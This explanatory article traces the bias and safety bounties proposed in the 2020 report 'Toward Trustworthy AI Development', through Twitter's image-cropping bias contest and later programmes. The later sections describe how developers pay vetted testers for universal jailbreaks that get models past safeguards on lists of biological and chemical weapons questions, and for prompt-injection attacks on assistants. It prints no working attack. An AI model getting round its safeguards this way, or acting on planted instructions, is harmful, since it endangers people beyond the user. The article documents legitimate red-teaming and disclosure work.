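# Bias and safety bounties in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020)

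## What the 2020 report proposed and why

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) try bias and safety bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who show that an AI system treats some groups of people unfairly, behaves dangerously, or has safeguards that fail. The idea came from bug bounties in computer security, where companies and government agencies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software.

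### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty starts with published terms. The organisation names the systems that outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for (the programme's scope), sets rules for testers' behaviour, and usually publishes a table of payments. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a platform on which federal agencies can run bug bounties (CISA, 2024). An agency may restrict its bounty to a small group of vetted researchers, and it fixes a pool of money in advance. The bounty closes when the pool runs out or the testing period ends.

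The rules matter because probing someone else's computer system can break the law. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the agency and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners advise software suppliers to set the widest scope they can, since attackers won't stay within it. Suppliers should also list forbidden acts, such as planting malware or deleting data, and offer "safe harbour", a written assurance that they will treat good-faith research as authorised and will not sue over it. This advice applies whether or not the supplier also pays researchers a bounty.

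Each report then follows a sequence that CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out. A researcher finds a flaw and sends the vendor a description. Staff check that the flaw is real and rank it against others in the queue, a step called triage. Agencies on CISA's platform sort flaws into five severity classes and base payment on the class, paying more for a critical flaw than for a moderate one. The vendor then writes and tests a fix, which the researcher may confirm. A public advisory describes the flaw and its remedy, and the organisations that run the software install the fix.

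The delay before public disclosure is negotiable. Vendors need time to finish a fix, but CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. They also advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements.

Rubinovitz (2018), in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, reported that an average company on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounty programmes, paid $100 to $1,000 per flaw. Google paid up to $31,337, and $3 million in total in 2016. A bounty can find flaws that an organisation's own testing missed. More than 500 researchers took part in Hack DHS, a bounty that the US Department of Homeland Security ran in phases between December 2021 and February 2023. One found a way past the security of the department's official website that could have let attackers send messages from the department's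 email addresses.

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) recall in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that relations between vendors and outside researchers were hostile at first. Bounties were a kind of compromise in which researchers got permission and pay, and companies could learn of a flaw and work on it before it became public.

### The report and its idea of a verifiable claim

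The 2020 report grew out of an expert workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, with 35 participants from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups. Five people led the writing and contributed equally. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger worked at the AI company OpenAI. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield were both affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Jasmine Wang was affiliated with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and McGill University, and did part of the work while at OpenAI. The title page lists 54 more people, with affiliations including Google, Intel, Stanford and Oxford.

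According to a note on the title page, everyone listed contributed ideas or work, but only the five lead authors stand behind the whole text. The bounty recommendation should therefore not be read as a commitment by OpenAI, Google or Intel. The lead authors also acknowledged that fewer than a third of the workshop participants were women, and that people of colour and low-income communities were under-represented. This is a real weakness in a proposal that is partly about bias.

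By the time of the report, more than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethics principles. Brundage and colleagues thought these were useful as a yardstick but far from sufficient, because they are not binding, it is often unclear what they require in practice, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a company follows its own. They pointed out that people board aircraft because laws, institutions and engineering norms support air safety, and that a manufacturer's publicity about safety would not be enough.

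"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" asked developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. This is looser than "verification" in computer science, which can mean a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Most claims about AI will never reach that standard, and the report asked only for more evidence than developers usually gave.

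The sample claims in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" vary widely in how hard they are to check. An inspector could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but it is much harder to say what would count as breaking a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". The report acknowledges that narrow claims are easier to check but that the public mostly cares about the general ones. A bounty has the same problem because it can only pay for flaws that someone has been able to describe in its terms.

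The report uses the word "mechanism" for any process, system or approach that produces evidence about a developer's behaviour. Each of its ten recommendations concerns one mechanism, and the third concerns bounties.

### The case for bounties

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" argues that few people with no tie to an AI developer look for bias or unsafe behaviour in its systems, because they have too little incentive to do so and no formal process for reporting what they find.

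The flaws that were known had been found in other ways. Some took serious research to uncover, such as the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in a health care algorithm affecting millions of patients. Ordinary users could raise problems on social media and in the newspapers, which is how allegations that the algorithm behind Apple's credit card discriminated by gender became public in 2019. New York opened an investigation. Journalists and civil society organisations had found many of the other flaws.

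Two writers had already argued in 2018 that bounties could help. One was Elazari Bar On, in the May article *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*. Researchers who audit algorithms often need to set up fake accounts or copy data from websites in bulk, and American anti-hacking law can make them liable for it. Security researchers faced the same law, but companies had worked around it with contracts that invited testing and paid for results. Elazari Bar On wanted a similar market for "bias bugs" but expected it to take years, because a bias bug did not yet cost a company as much as a large data breach. Firms might begin with unpaid reporting schemes or a handful of invited testers.

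Rubinovitz, later a co-author of the 2020 report, was more concerned with the people whom biased systems harm. They might get an apology and a fix if the press took up their case, but nobody paid them for documenting the problem. Rubinovitz proposed that large companies extend their security bounties to bias, with each company defining bias by its own stated values. If companies did not volunteer, governments could require such programmes, most easily for software that governments use themselves. The technology news site VentureBeat credited Rubinovitz alone with the idea when the report came out. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) traces it to two articles from 2018, which seems fairer.

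A bounty would supply the missing reward and reporting channel. Brundage and colleagues expected that users who could report a concern to the developer and be paid for it might do so instead of going to the press. They cited the many millions of dollars that companies had paid for reports of security bugs as some evidence for this, and added that going public is still right in some cases. The evidence is indirect, since it shows only that people will report security flaws for money. A pilot would have to find out whether they would report bias in the same way.

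For safety, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed bounties for anyone who finds a counterexample to a developer's specific technical claim. A developer might claim that an algorithm explores safely, meaning that it can try unfamiliar actions while it learns without doing damage, or that a model is robust to distributional shift, meaning that it keeps working when conditions differ from those in its training data. The report also suggested attaching rewards to model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's performance and limits. A developer could then pay for any new kind of bad behaviour that the card leaves out.

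The last step in the argument is that the more people examine a system, the more likely someone is to confirm or refute the claims about it. Confirming is much harder than refuting, because a single reproducible counterexample can refute a claim of safe exploration, while a bounty that turns up nothing is only as informative as the search behind it. If the hunters would find a certain flaw, if it existed, with probability *p*, then finding nothing multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 1 − *p*. The odds fall by 90% if *p* is 0.9, but by only 10% if *p* is 0.1. An outsider would need to know how many people looked, and with what access, before giving much weight to a clean record.

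### Bounties beside the other mechanisms

Four other mechanisms in the report also expose flaws or make them traceable. They differ from bounties, and from each other, in who looks for flaws and what the search produces.

| Mechanism | Who looks | Access | When | Resulting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders who take up the offer | As much as the developer grants, perhaps only the finished product | Mainly once a trained system exists | Reports of particular flaws |
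| Red teaming | A dedicated team, usually the developer's own | Internal | Before and during deployment | Findings for the developer; for others, mainly the knowledge that a team exists |
| Third-party audit | An independent body | Privileged, including private information | At any stage, looking at present or past conduct | A judgement on whether a claim is accurate |
| Incident sharing | Developers, and volunteers who collect public cases | Whatever the developer or the press discloses | After a system has misbehaved | Case studies and databases |
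| Audit trail | Auditors, regulators and accident investigators, if they ask | The records themselves | Recording throughout, reading afterwards | A traceable log of how people built and used the system |

Bounties are most similar to red teaming, in which a team looks for flaws by thinking and acting as an attacker would. The report says that red teaming mostly uses a developer's internal resources, while a bounty gives outside individuals a way to raise concerns. A red team can start before release and knows the system well, but it usually works for the company whose claims are in question. Brundage and colleagues thought that having a red team could support trust only to the extent that the company demonstrably used effective methods. They hoped for a community of red teamers from several organisations, partly so that smaller developers could share the cost.

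Developers can give outside auditors access to confidential material, such as the sources of training data or the records of safety tests. This lets auditors vouch for claims that bounty hunters can't verify from a system's outputs. But someone has to pay the auditors, who then need strong incentives to report truthfully on whoever pays them. In 2020 there were also no established techniques for auditing AI systems. The report therefore proposes only a task force to study how audits might work and who might fund them, but treats bounties as ready for a trial.

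Incident sharing is difficult because a company that admits to a failure bears the damage to its reputation while everyone else learns from it. The report counts behaviour that *could* cause harm as an incident, so a bounty finding would qualify if the developer chose to publish it. Audit trails, which the report compares to the flight recorders on commercial aircraft, help people investigate problems later but don't find them. A bounty hunter may be able to show that a system treats two groups differently, and the audit trail may help explain how that happened.

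In their 2021 article, Avin and colleagues divided this group in two. They classed red teams and audit trails as practices that developers adopt internally, and audits, bounties and incident sharing as ways to give external parties a reason to evaluate developers and pass the results to users.

The remaining five mechanisms are interpretability research (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), privacy-preserving machine learning, security features in AI hardware, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academic researchers. That funding also matters to bounties. Testers need little computing power to probe a system remotely, but Brundage and colleagues note that running a local copy makes testing easier and could reveal faults that remote testing misses.

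### The limits the authors conceded

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that developers *pilot* bounties, but it heavily qualifies the recommendation. It says that bounties are not sufficient to ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair. Some properties may stay hard to discover whatever the reward, and there might be too few bounty hunters to create strong assurances. A poorly specified bounty could even do harm by drawing people into the wrong work and so affecting the supply of talent, a concern for which the report cites the security expert Katie Moussouris. The report makes only the modest positive claim that bounties *might* increase the scrutiny that AI systems receive, compared with 2020.

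The report also questions how far the comparison with software security holds. Bias and unsafe exploration have different causes and remedies, so they may need separate kinds of bounty. Some AI flaws have no ready fix, but a developer might still pay for reports of them, because an accurate warning is useful to users. Security researchers commonly give a vendor a fixed period to respond before they go public, and the AI field had no comparable norm. The report lists six such issues for anyone setting up a programme, from rates of pay to the handling of fixes, and leaves them open.

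Another limit of all ten mechanisms is that showing a claim to be false does not oblige anyone to act on it. A bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, but the developer still decides what to do about it. The people who suffer most from a harmful system also often lack the political power to resist it. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues held that regulation would be necessary as well.

In December 2021, a few months after Twitter ran a first bias bounty, twelve of the report's 59 authors restated seven of its mechanisms, including bounties, in the journal *Science*. Avin and colleagues left out the three mechanisms that concern hardware and computing power. They also cautioned that bounties do not shift the burden of testing away from developers, who should put more resources into finding and addressing biases and vulnerabilities before they release a product.

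## The design problems the report left open, and the bias bounties that tested them

Brundage and colleagues recommended a pilot without designing one. They listed six matters that a developer would have to settle first, citing Rubinovitz's earlier article, and gave each of them a single line:

- rates of pay for flaws of different scale and severity
- a process for soliciting and judging submissions
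- a process for disclosing findings in good time
- a suitable interface for reporting problems in systems already in use
- a process for handling reports and deploying fixes
- a way to avoid perverse incentives

Computer security has workable answers to most of these problems, largely because people can agree on whether a flaw exists. Kyra Yee, an engineer who later helped run Twitter's bias bounty, explained the difference in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Whether an outsider can hack into a system has a clear answer, but people disagree about which outcomes are harmful and what fairness means. Without some agreement on severity, a developer can't set payouts in advance, and judges will struggle to defend their decisions to the people they turn down.

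Flaws in a model are also harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A software vendor can often patch the faulty code, but a model may have learned a bias from its training data, and the remedy may be to collect new data and train again. Paying for a warning alone allows for this, though Brundage and colleagues wanted more care where a model is already part of widely used products. The approach is sensible, but it makes a bounty less likely to lead to an improvement, since a developer could pay for a warning, publish it and change nothing.

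AI had no agreed norms for disclosure. Brundage and colleagues added in a footnote that even a publicly advertised bounty may keep its submissions private, and that the programme will give outsiders little assurance unless the developer has an explicit policy for dealing with submissions promptly and legitimately.

### Twitter's contest

Twitter, now called X, was the first company to try a bias bounty. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, noticed that the site's automatic image cropping favoured Madland's white face over a Black colleague's. Thousands of users then ran their own tests. The cropping relied on a saliency model, which is trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict where a person would look first in a picture. Twitter's investigation confirmed that the model tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. The company published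 the results in May 2021 and partly withdrew the tool.

Rumman Chowdhury, who directed Twitter's machine learning ethics team, then proposed a bounty. According to Tech Brew, the team had about four weeks to plan it before DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. Twitter (2021) announced a contest that would run from 30 July to 6 August, and gave entrants the saliency model and the code that turned its predictions into a crop. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. One of the four judges, Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, was also one of the 2020 report's 59 authors.

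An entry consisted of a written description of a harm and a link to code and data that reproduced it. Under the scoring rubric, which Kucenko and colleagues describe in detail, points depended first on the type of harm. A harm that arose from an ordinary photograph scored more than one that needed a doctored image, and denigration, stereotyping and under-representation scored more than reputational, psychological or economic damage. The judges then applied multipliers for severity, the number of users affected, and harm measured across several aspects of identity at once. They also used multipliers to reward a well-argued method, a conclusive demonstration and creativity. Finally, they considered the likelihood of the harm for ordinary photographs and the ease of the attack for doctored ones.

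About 32 entries arrived, most of them in the last few hours, and the team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them. The $7,000 in prizes went to five entrants:

| Prize | Finding |
|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | The model preferred younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
| Second, $1,000 | In pictures of several people, it almost never picked out those with white hair |
| Third, $500 | It treated memes in English and in Arabic script differently, favouring the English |
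| Most innovative, $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable, $1,000 | Adding padding around an image could defeat the cropping |

Twitter had asked entrants for a substantial new contribution beyond its own paper, so they were in effect testing how complete the company's account of its model was. Brundage and colleagues had imagined much the same when they suggested paying people to find bad behaviour that a model card omits. By that measure the contest worked, because Yee conceded that the internal study had reduced race to Black and white, and within a week outsiders had documented problems of age, disability and language that it did not cover.

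The organisers drew similar lessons. In a post quoted by Hi-Network, Yee and a colleague, Irene Font Peradejordi, wrote that the contest had quickly uncovered a wide range of problems, many of them outside the usual focus on race and gender. Several entries dealt with the Global South, and some entrants had no background in machine learning. They also concluded that the biases seemed to lie in the saliency model itself and often came from its eye-tracking data. Such data are openly available and used by other organisations, so the findings could be useful beyond Twitter.

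### How the contest handled the six problems

Pay was the most obvious weakness. The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases* compared the prizes with Twitter's security bounty, which then offered $7,700 for a flaw that let someone take over an account. One such report would have earned more than all five bias winners combined. About 25 entrants received nothing. Because a contest pays by rank, a serious finding can go unrewarded if others are better, whereas an ordinary bug bounty pays for each new flaw that qualifies. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy organisation, pointed out that the users who had reported the problem in 2020 got no reward or recognition either.

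The League's Sasha Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that parts of the rubric were good, particularly the points for explaining how a bias would harm a community, but objected to extra points for the number of people affected. The worst harms often fall on small groups, such as trans people or people who are marginalised in several ways at once, and the rubric gave researchers a reason to look for biases that affect larger groups instead. This is the kind of perverse incentive the 2020 report warned about. The judges and organisers evidently saw the rubric's limits too, because they created honourable mentions on the spot for important findings that had not scored well. Twitter did not publish the winning entries' scores, so outsiders could not see how the rubric worked in practice.

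Twitter did better on disclosure, since entrants could publish their findings after a set time without its approval, and it invited the winners to present their work at DEF CON. The reporting channel was much narrower, because entrants had to supply working code and the channel closed after a week. Twitter warned that it would close any bias report sent to its permanent security bounty as "Not Applicable". Bogdan Kulynych, who won first prize, had some doubts about how rigorous such quick work could be. But in a tweet quoted in Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*, Kulynych welcomed the speed because harmful software would no longer stay in use for years while researchers gathered rigorous proof.

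A Twitter spokesperson told the news site ZDNet, in a report that Hi-Network republished, that the company wanted to reward the people who do this work and to learn about the harms such a model could cause, rather than to find further changes to make to the product. This was an easy case for a bounty that sought information without a fix, because Twitter had already withdrawn most of the tool.

Several critics thought that Twitter had picked a safe target. The model's faults were public, its code was already open, and Twitter's own researchers had written about it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch called it a relatively unimportant algorithm and noted that those that rank posts and target advertisements stayed closed. The researcher Paola Lopez argued that even the access on offer was shallow. Entrants could feed in pictures and get back heat maps, scores and crops, but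 they could not see why the model scored one face higher than another, and Twitter could still claim to be transparent. Lopez has a point about the model's inner workings, but the winners found biases without knowing their cause. The choice of target matters more, because a company that decides which of its systems outsiders may examine can leave out the ones the public most needs to know about.

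Openness also brought bad publicity. Tech Brew noted that headlines focused on the newly found faults, with NBC News calling the algorithm "also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". Chowdhury hoped to make the contest permanent but acknowledged that this would take a lot of investment. Twitter has not held another public bias bounty.

The Algorithmic Justice League used the contest as a case study in *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, a report based partly on interviews with people who run security bounties. The report argued that a bounty is useful only to an organisation with the "digestive systems" to rank, assess and act on submissions. It also raised concerns about commercial bounty platforms, which earn their money from the companies under test. This tends to sway decisions such as whether a submission may become public. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022),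 the report's main recommendations include guaranteeing some form of public disclosure.

### Later contests

The US Department of Defense ran a bias bounty in 2024 with two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd. Kucenko and colleagues report that entrants had about six weeks to question an open-source language model through a chat window and look for answers that discriminated against legally protected groups in situations relevant to the department. Entrants had to be based in the United States but didn't need to know how to code. The $24,000 prize fund offered $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000 to the top three, and $250 to anyone who passed a qualifying stage. The fund had enough for 32 of these smaller payments, so people could earn money for useful entries that didn't place in the top three.

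The winner, a security professional named Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that a superior officer was a man, often answering "yes, sir!" Both findings would matter to an armed force that wanted to use such a model, and a benchmark written for civilian use might well miss the assumption about officers. But the model was not the department's own product, and Kucenko and colleagues could not determine the disclosure rules from public sources. They also found no trace of a second contest, although the department had described this one as the first of two.

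Other contests called "bias bounties" involved a different kind of task. In 2022 Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit whose founders had organised Twitter's contest, offered $16,000 for models that could label computer-generated faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Entrants received 15,000 images, and their models scored higher for being accurate and for having smaller differences in accuracy between groups. The contest may have produced better tools for detecting bias in other systems, but it did not test any company's system. Kucenko and colleagues could not find any announcement of the winners.

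Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Chowdhury leads, held three contests in 2024, each with about $10,000 in prizes. The first came closest to a search for flaws, because its beginners looked for gaps in a dataset of problematic chatbot prompts and wrote new prompts that drew out harmful answers. More advanced entrants generated artificial data or built a model to predict which prompts would cause trouble. In the second contest, entrants built classifiers for extremist images, and in the third, many worked on predicting where trees could be planted in India. Such work can train people for a new profession, one of Humane Intelligence's stated aims, but it gives the public no evidence about a particular developer's claims.

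### An automatic method for judging, paying and fixing

Reviewing 32 entries in a weekend is hard, and a permanent programme might receive thousands. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed automating the review for one kind of bias, where a model makes avoidable errors on some group.

A hunter submits a rule *g* that picks out a group, and a model *h* that makes fewer errors on that group than the existing model *f*. The rule may be as complicated as the hunter likes, and the group need not match any legal category. The hunter must include *h* to show that improvement is possible. Otherwise, a hunter could claim a reward for pointing out that a face recognition system does badly on partly hidden faces, which may be difficult for any system.

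The organiser then compares *f* and *h* on data held back from the hunters. This guards against cherry-picked examples and models that have memorised the available data. If *h* does better on the group by a sufficient margin, the organiser fixes the system by using the submitted *h* for people in the group and *f* for everyone else.

Suppose a system serves 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the group. The old model gets 30 of these 100 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. Nothing changes for the other 900, so the system makes ten fewer mistakes per 1,000 people, and overall error falls by one percentage point. In general, the fall equals the group's share of users multiplied by the improvement within the group, here 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Unlike many methods for making models fairer, this one does not give up any overall accuracy. Globus-Harris and colleagues also proved that once the system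 has accepted an improvement for a group, later updates will not raise that group's error by much.

The organiser can base each payment on the same product. Since each payment then corresponds to a fall in overall error, and error cannot fall below zero, the organiser can work out the maximum cost beforehand. At $1,000 per percentage point, a model that starts with 15% error could cost about $15,000 at most. The process ends either with the best predictions the available information allows or with a model that the hunters can't improve. In the second case, how reassuring the result is depends on the hunters' skill.

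This way of paying has the same drawback as Twitter's rubric. If a group makes up 0.5% of users and its error falls from 60% to 20%, the people concerned gain far more than those in the first example, but overall error falls by only 0.2 points and the work would earn $200 instead of $1,000. Part of the difficulty is statistical, because a held-back sample of 1,000 people would contain about five members of such a group, too few to confirm much. An organiser could pay extra for small groups, but would lose the simple limit on cost and still need more data about them.

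The framework also can't make up for gaps in the data. If the developer collected too few examples of a group, or unrepresentative ones, the model may look accurate for that group and fail in use. If the data lack the information that would best predict outcomes for a group, no hunter can supply a better model. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that suggests the developer needs better data. The method also needs a correct answer for each case, so it would suit a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, but would help little with a stereotype in a chatbot's reply or with deciding whose face a cropped photo should show.

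In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania, those who combined their own analysis of the data with automated searches did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. The framework can also run with software in place of human bounty hunters, so this result is modest support for including people.

### Why so few companies followed

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programmes, all American. Four were public, and the fifth was a private service from Bugcrowd, which recruits security researchers to test clients' language models and pays more for more severe biases. Twitter was the only company they found that had held a bias bounty on its own AI tool. The search covered only English-language material, and a company may have run a bounty privately or after the search. Still, the market research firm Forrester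 had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022, and by late 2024 there was no public sign that they had.

Most of the reasons in the survey come from commentators, particularly the AI scientist Lance Eliot, rather than from companies explaining their own decisions. A bounty may look like an admission of bias, and it invites bad publicity. Staff have to check every report, and larger rewards attract more careless ones. Hunters need enough access to find a bias, but that access might also help an attacker. Some hunters might threaten to publish unless the company pays more. A company may also learn that it has to rebuild or withdraw a profitable system. Kayser-Bril's explanation, like Elazari Bar On's in 2018, is more economic. The people a biased algorithm harms are often not its paying customers, and regulators seldom intervene. This seems the more basic reason,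 because companies run security bounties even though those also bring many poor reports and embarrassing findings.

Participants in a workshop on how queer people view bias bounties raised a different objection, that companies should not host them. Dennler, later a co-author of the survey, reported the results in 2023 with colleagues including Yee and Font Peradejordi from Twitter's contest. Participants saw a conflict of interest when a company defines harm, judges the reports and decides whether to act on them. They feared that a company would neglect queer users for being a minority, and that taking part could expose people to hateful material or reveal their sexuality against their will. Dennler and colleagues concluded that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them.

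Community ownership would answer some of the complaints about Twitter's contest, since a community could choose which harms matter and would have no reason to give them less weight because the community is small. But it would not give the community access to a closed model or oblige a developer to fix anything, so the workshop paper also calls for outside incentives for companies. Kucenko and colleagues are more cautious, noting that companies already reluctant to run a bounty may see even shared design as a further burden. They propose case studies in which organisers and affected users design a programme together.

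## The safety bounties AI developers opened

Few companies copied Twitter's bias bounty, but the largest AI developers began paying outsiders to find other kinds of flaws. Most started with security bounties for their AI products, which cover flaws such as a way to read another customer's chatbot conversations. Safety bounties, which reward reports of dangerous behaviour by the model itself, came later and usually had narrower terms.

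### A promise to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The fourth commitment was to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. A company could do this by setting up bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty.

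The promise resembles the 2020 recommendation, but the resemblance does not show that the recommendation led to it. Anthropic cited the White House commitments and a similar G7 code of conduct when it announced a safety bounty in August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its own safety bounties mentioned "Toward Trustworthy AI Development".

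Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the fourth commitment into two yes-or-no tests, one for setting up bounties, contests or prizes and one for adding AI systems to an existing programme. The companies averaged 34.4%, and eight of them scored zero. That average is 11 of a possible 32 points, so of the other eight companies, three must have passed both tests and five only one.

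A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document from the company that adequately showed it had kept the promise. The company may have run a private programme, or published something that the search missed. Wang and colleagues were still surprised by the low scores, since a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise its bounty. A zero is therefore stronger evidence of a broken promise here than on the commitment to protect model weights, where a company may have security reasons for saying little.

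OpenAI passed both tests even though its public bounty did not pay for reports about how its models behaved. Under the White House wording, a company could keep the promise with an ordinary security bounty.

### Security bounties that leave out model behaviour

OpenAI opened that bounty in April 2023, with a top reward of $20,000. Participants could look for security flaws in ChatGPT and in the interface that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models, but they had to report model safety issues through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI's reason was that safety issues are not individual bugs that engineers can fix directly, and that investigating them takes specialists a great deal of research. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, reported that hundreds of people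 signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours.

Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, have set similar limits on what their bounties cover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies, including on whether they reward outsiders for finding problems in how their systems behave. As of 3 June 2026, the cutoff for the index's evidence, xAI paid up to $20,000 for conventional flaws, such as faulty log-ins and exposed data, and explicitly excluded model behaviour and AI safety issues. Researchers had to keep a finding confidential until xAI closed the report.

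Meta paid between $500 and $30,000 for privacy and security flaws in its AI products, including ways of extracting a model's training data. Anyone could take part, and participants could publish their findings after giving Meta a reasonable time to investigate. According to the index's summary, Meta's bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed entry, which is better evidence because it links to Meta's own terms, lists only privacy and security.

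Google launched a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025, building on one that had covered some misuse of its AI products since 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the highest reward, up to $20,000, is for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Gemini or the AI features in Google Search. Reporting the same attack on a less prominent product earns up to $15,000. Google also pays for reports of attacks that leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters.

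Anyone outside sanctioned territories may take part, and Google adjusts the reward for the quality of the report. Researchers decide when to publish, though Google expects advance notice. These publication terms are more generous than those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties. But Google does not pay for jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues, where a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developer intended. The exclusion of prompt injection may be less strict than it sounds, because planted text that got an assistant to alter someone's account would cause the harm that earns the top reward.

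### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

Google's public explanation is that a vulnerability reward programme is the wrong format for problems with what a model writes. Google encourages people to report these problems through the feedback functions in its products, with details of the model and the context. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes two more specific reasons from Google's policies, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

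The first is a good reason not to pay a bounty for a rude answer, which bothers only the user who sought it. It doesn't apply to a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a weapon, because those instructions endanger people outside the session.

The second reason conflicts with the 2020 report's view that a developer can usefully pay for a warning it cannot yet act on. Google's position is stronger if jailbreaks are so common that a bounty would repeatedly pay for variations on a known weakness. But a company can avoid this by paying only for jailbreaks that are both new and serious, as Anthropic had done for more than a year by then.

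Google's feedback functions let people send reports, but they do not offer the payment that Brundage and colleagues thought outsiders needed. Google also keeps the documentation, so the public gets no warning unless Google chooses to publish one.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

By August 2024, Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore not quite right to report that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic's new programme targeted universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across many different requests.

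In these programmes, the company writes a fixed list of harmful questions that the model should refuse to answer. Approved participants look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer a required number of them. Twitter's judges had to argue about which harms were worse, but here the company only has to check whether the method gets enough answers. The format is also close to the 2020 report's idea of paying for counterexamples to a specific technical claim, which in this case is roughly that no single method will defeat the safeguards on the whole list.

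| Programme | What participants attack | Subject of the questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Unreleased safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry (ten questions) | $25,000 |
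| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | Biology (five questions) | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, terms in June 2026 | Filters | Biology | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Biology | $50,000 |

Both of Anthropic's earlier programmes tested safeguards before release, when the company could still fix flaws without exposing the public to them. In the second, Anthropic (2025) asked participants to defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters based on written principles about what the model may discuss. A developer may be able to improve such a filter without rebuilding the model behind it, which partly answers the objection that jailbreaks have no fix. The programme ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that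 people had seen on social media or public forums, if they concerned biological threats.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt, entered in a fresh chat, got answers to all ten of its questions without setting off the company's moderation system. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions and dropped the prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success. In July OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward.

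Paying the full sum only for the first success has the same drawback as Twitter's ranked prizes, since a second, quite different jailbreak might earn much less or nothing. Anthropic handles this better by offering up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak.

Both companies restrict who can take part. OpenAI invites people from a vetted list of biology red teamers and considers applications, which ask for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne and said in 2024 that it would begin by invitation and open up later. The Future of Life Institute still listed the programme as private in June 2026. Vetting is understandable, because a method for getting a model to explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous.

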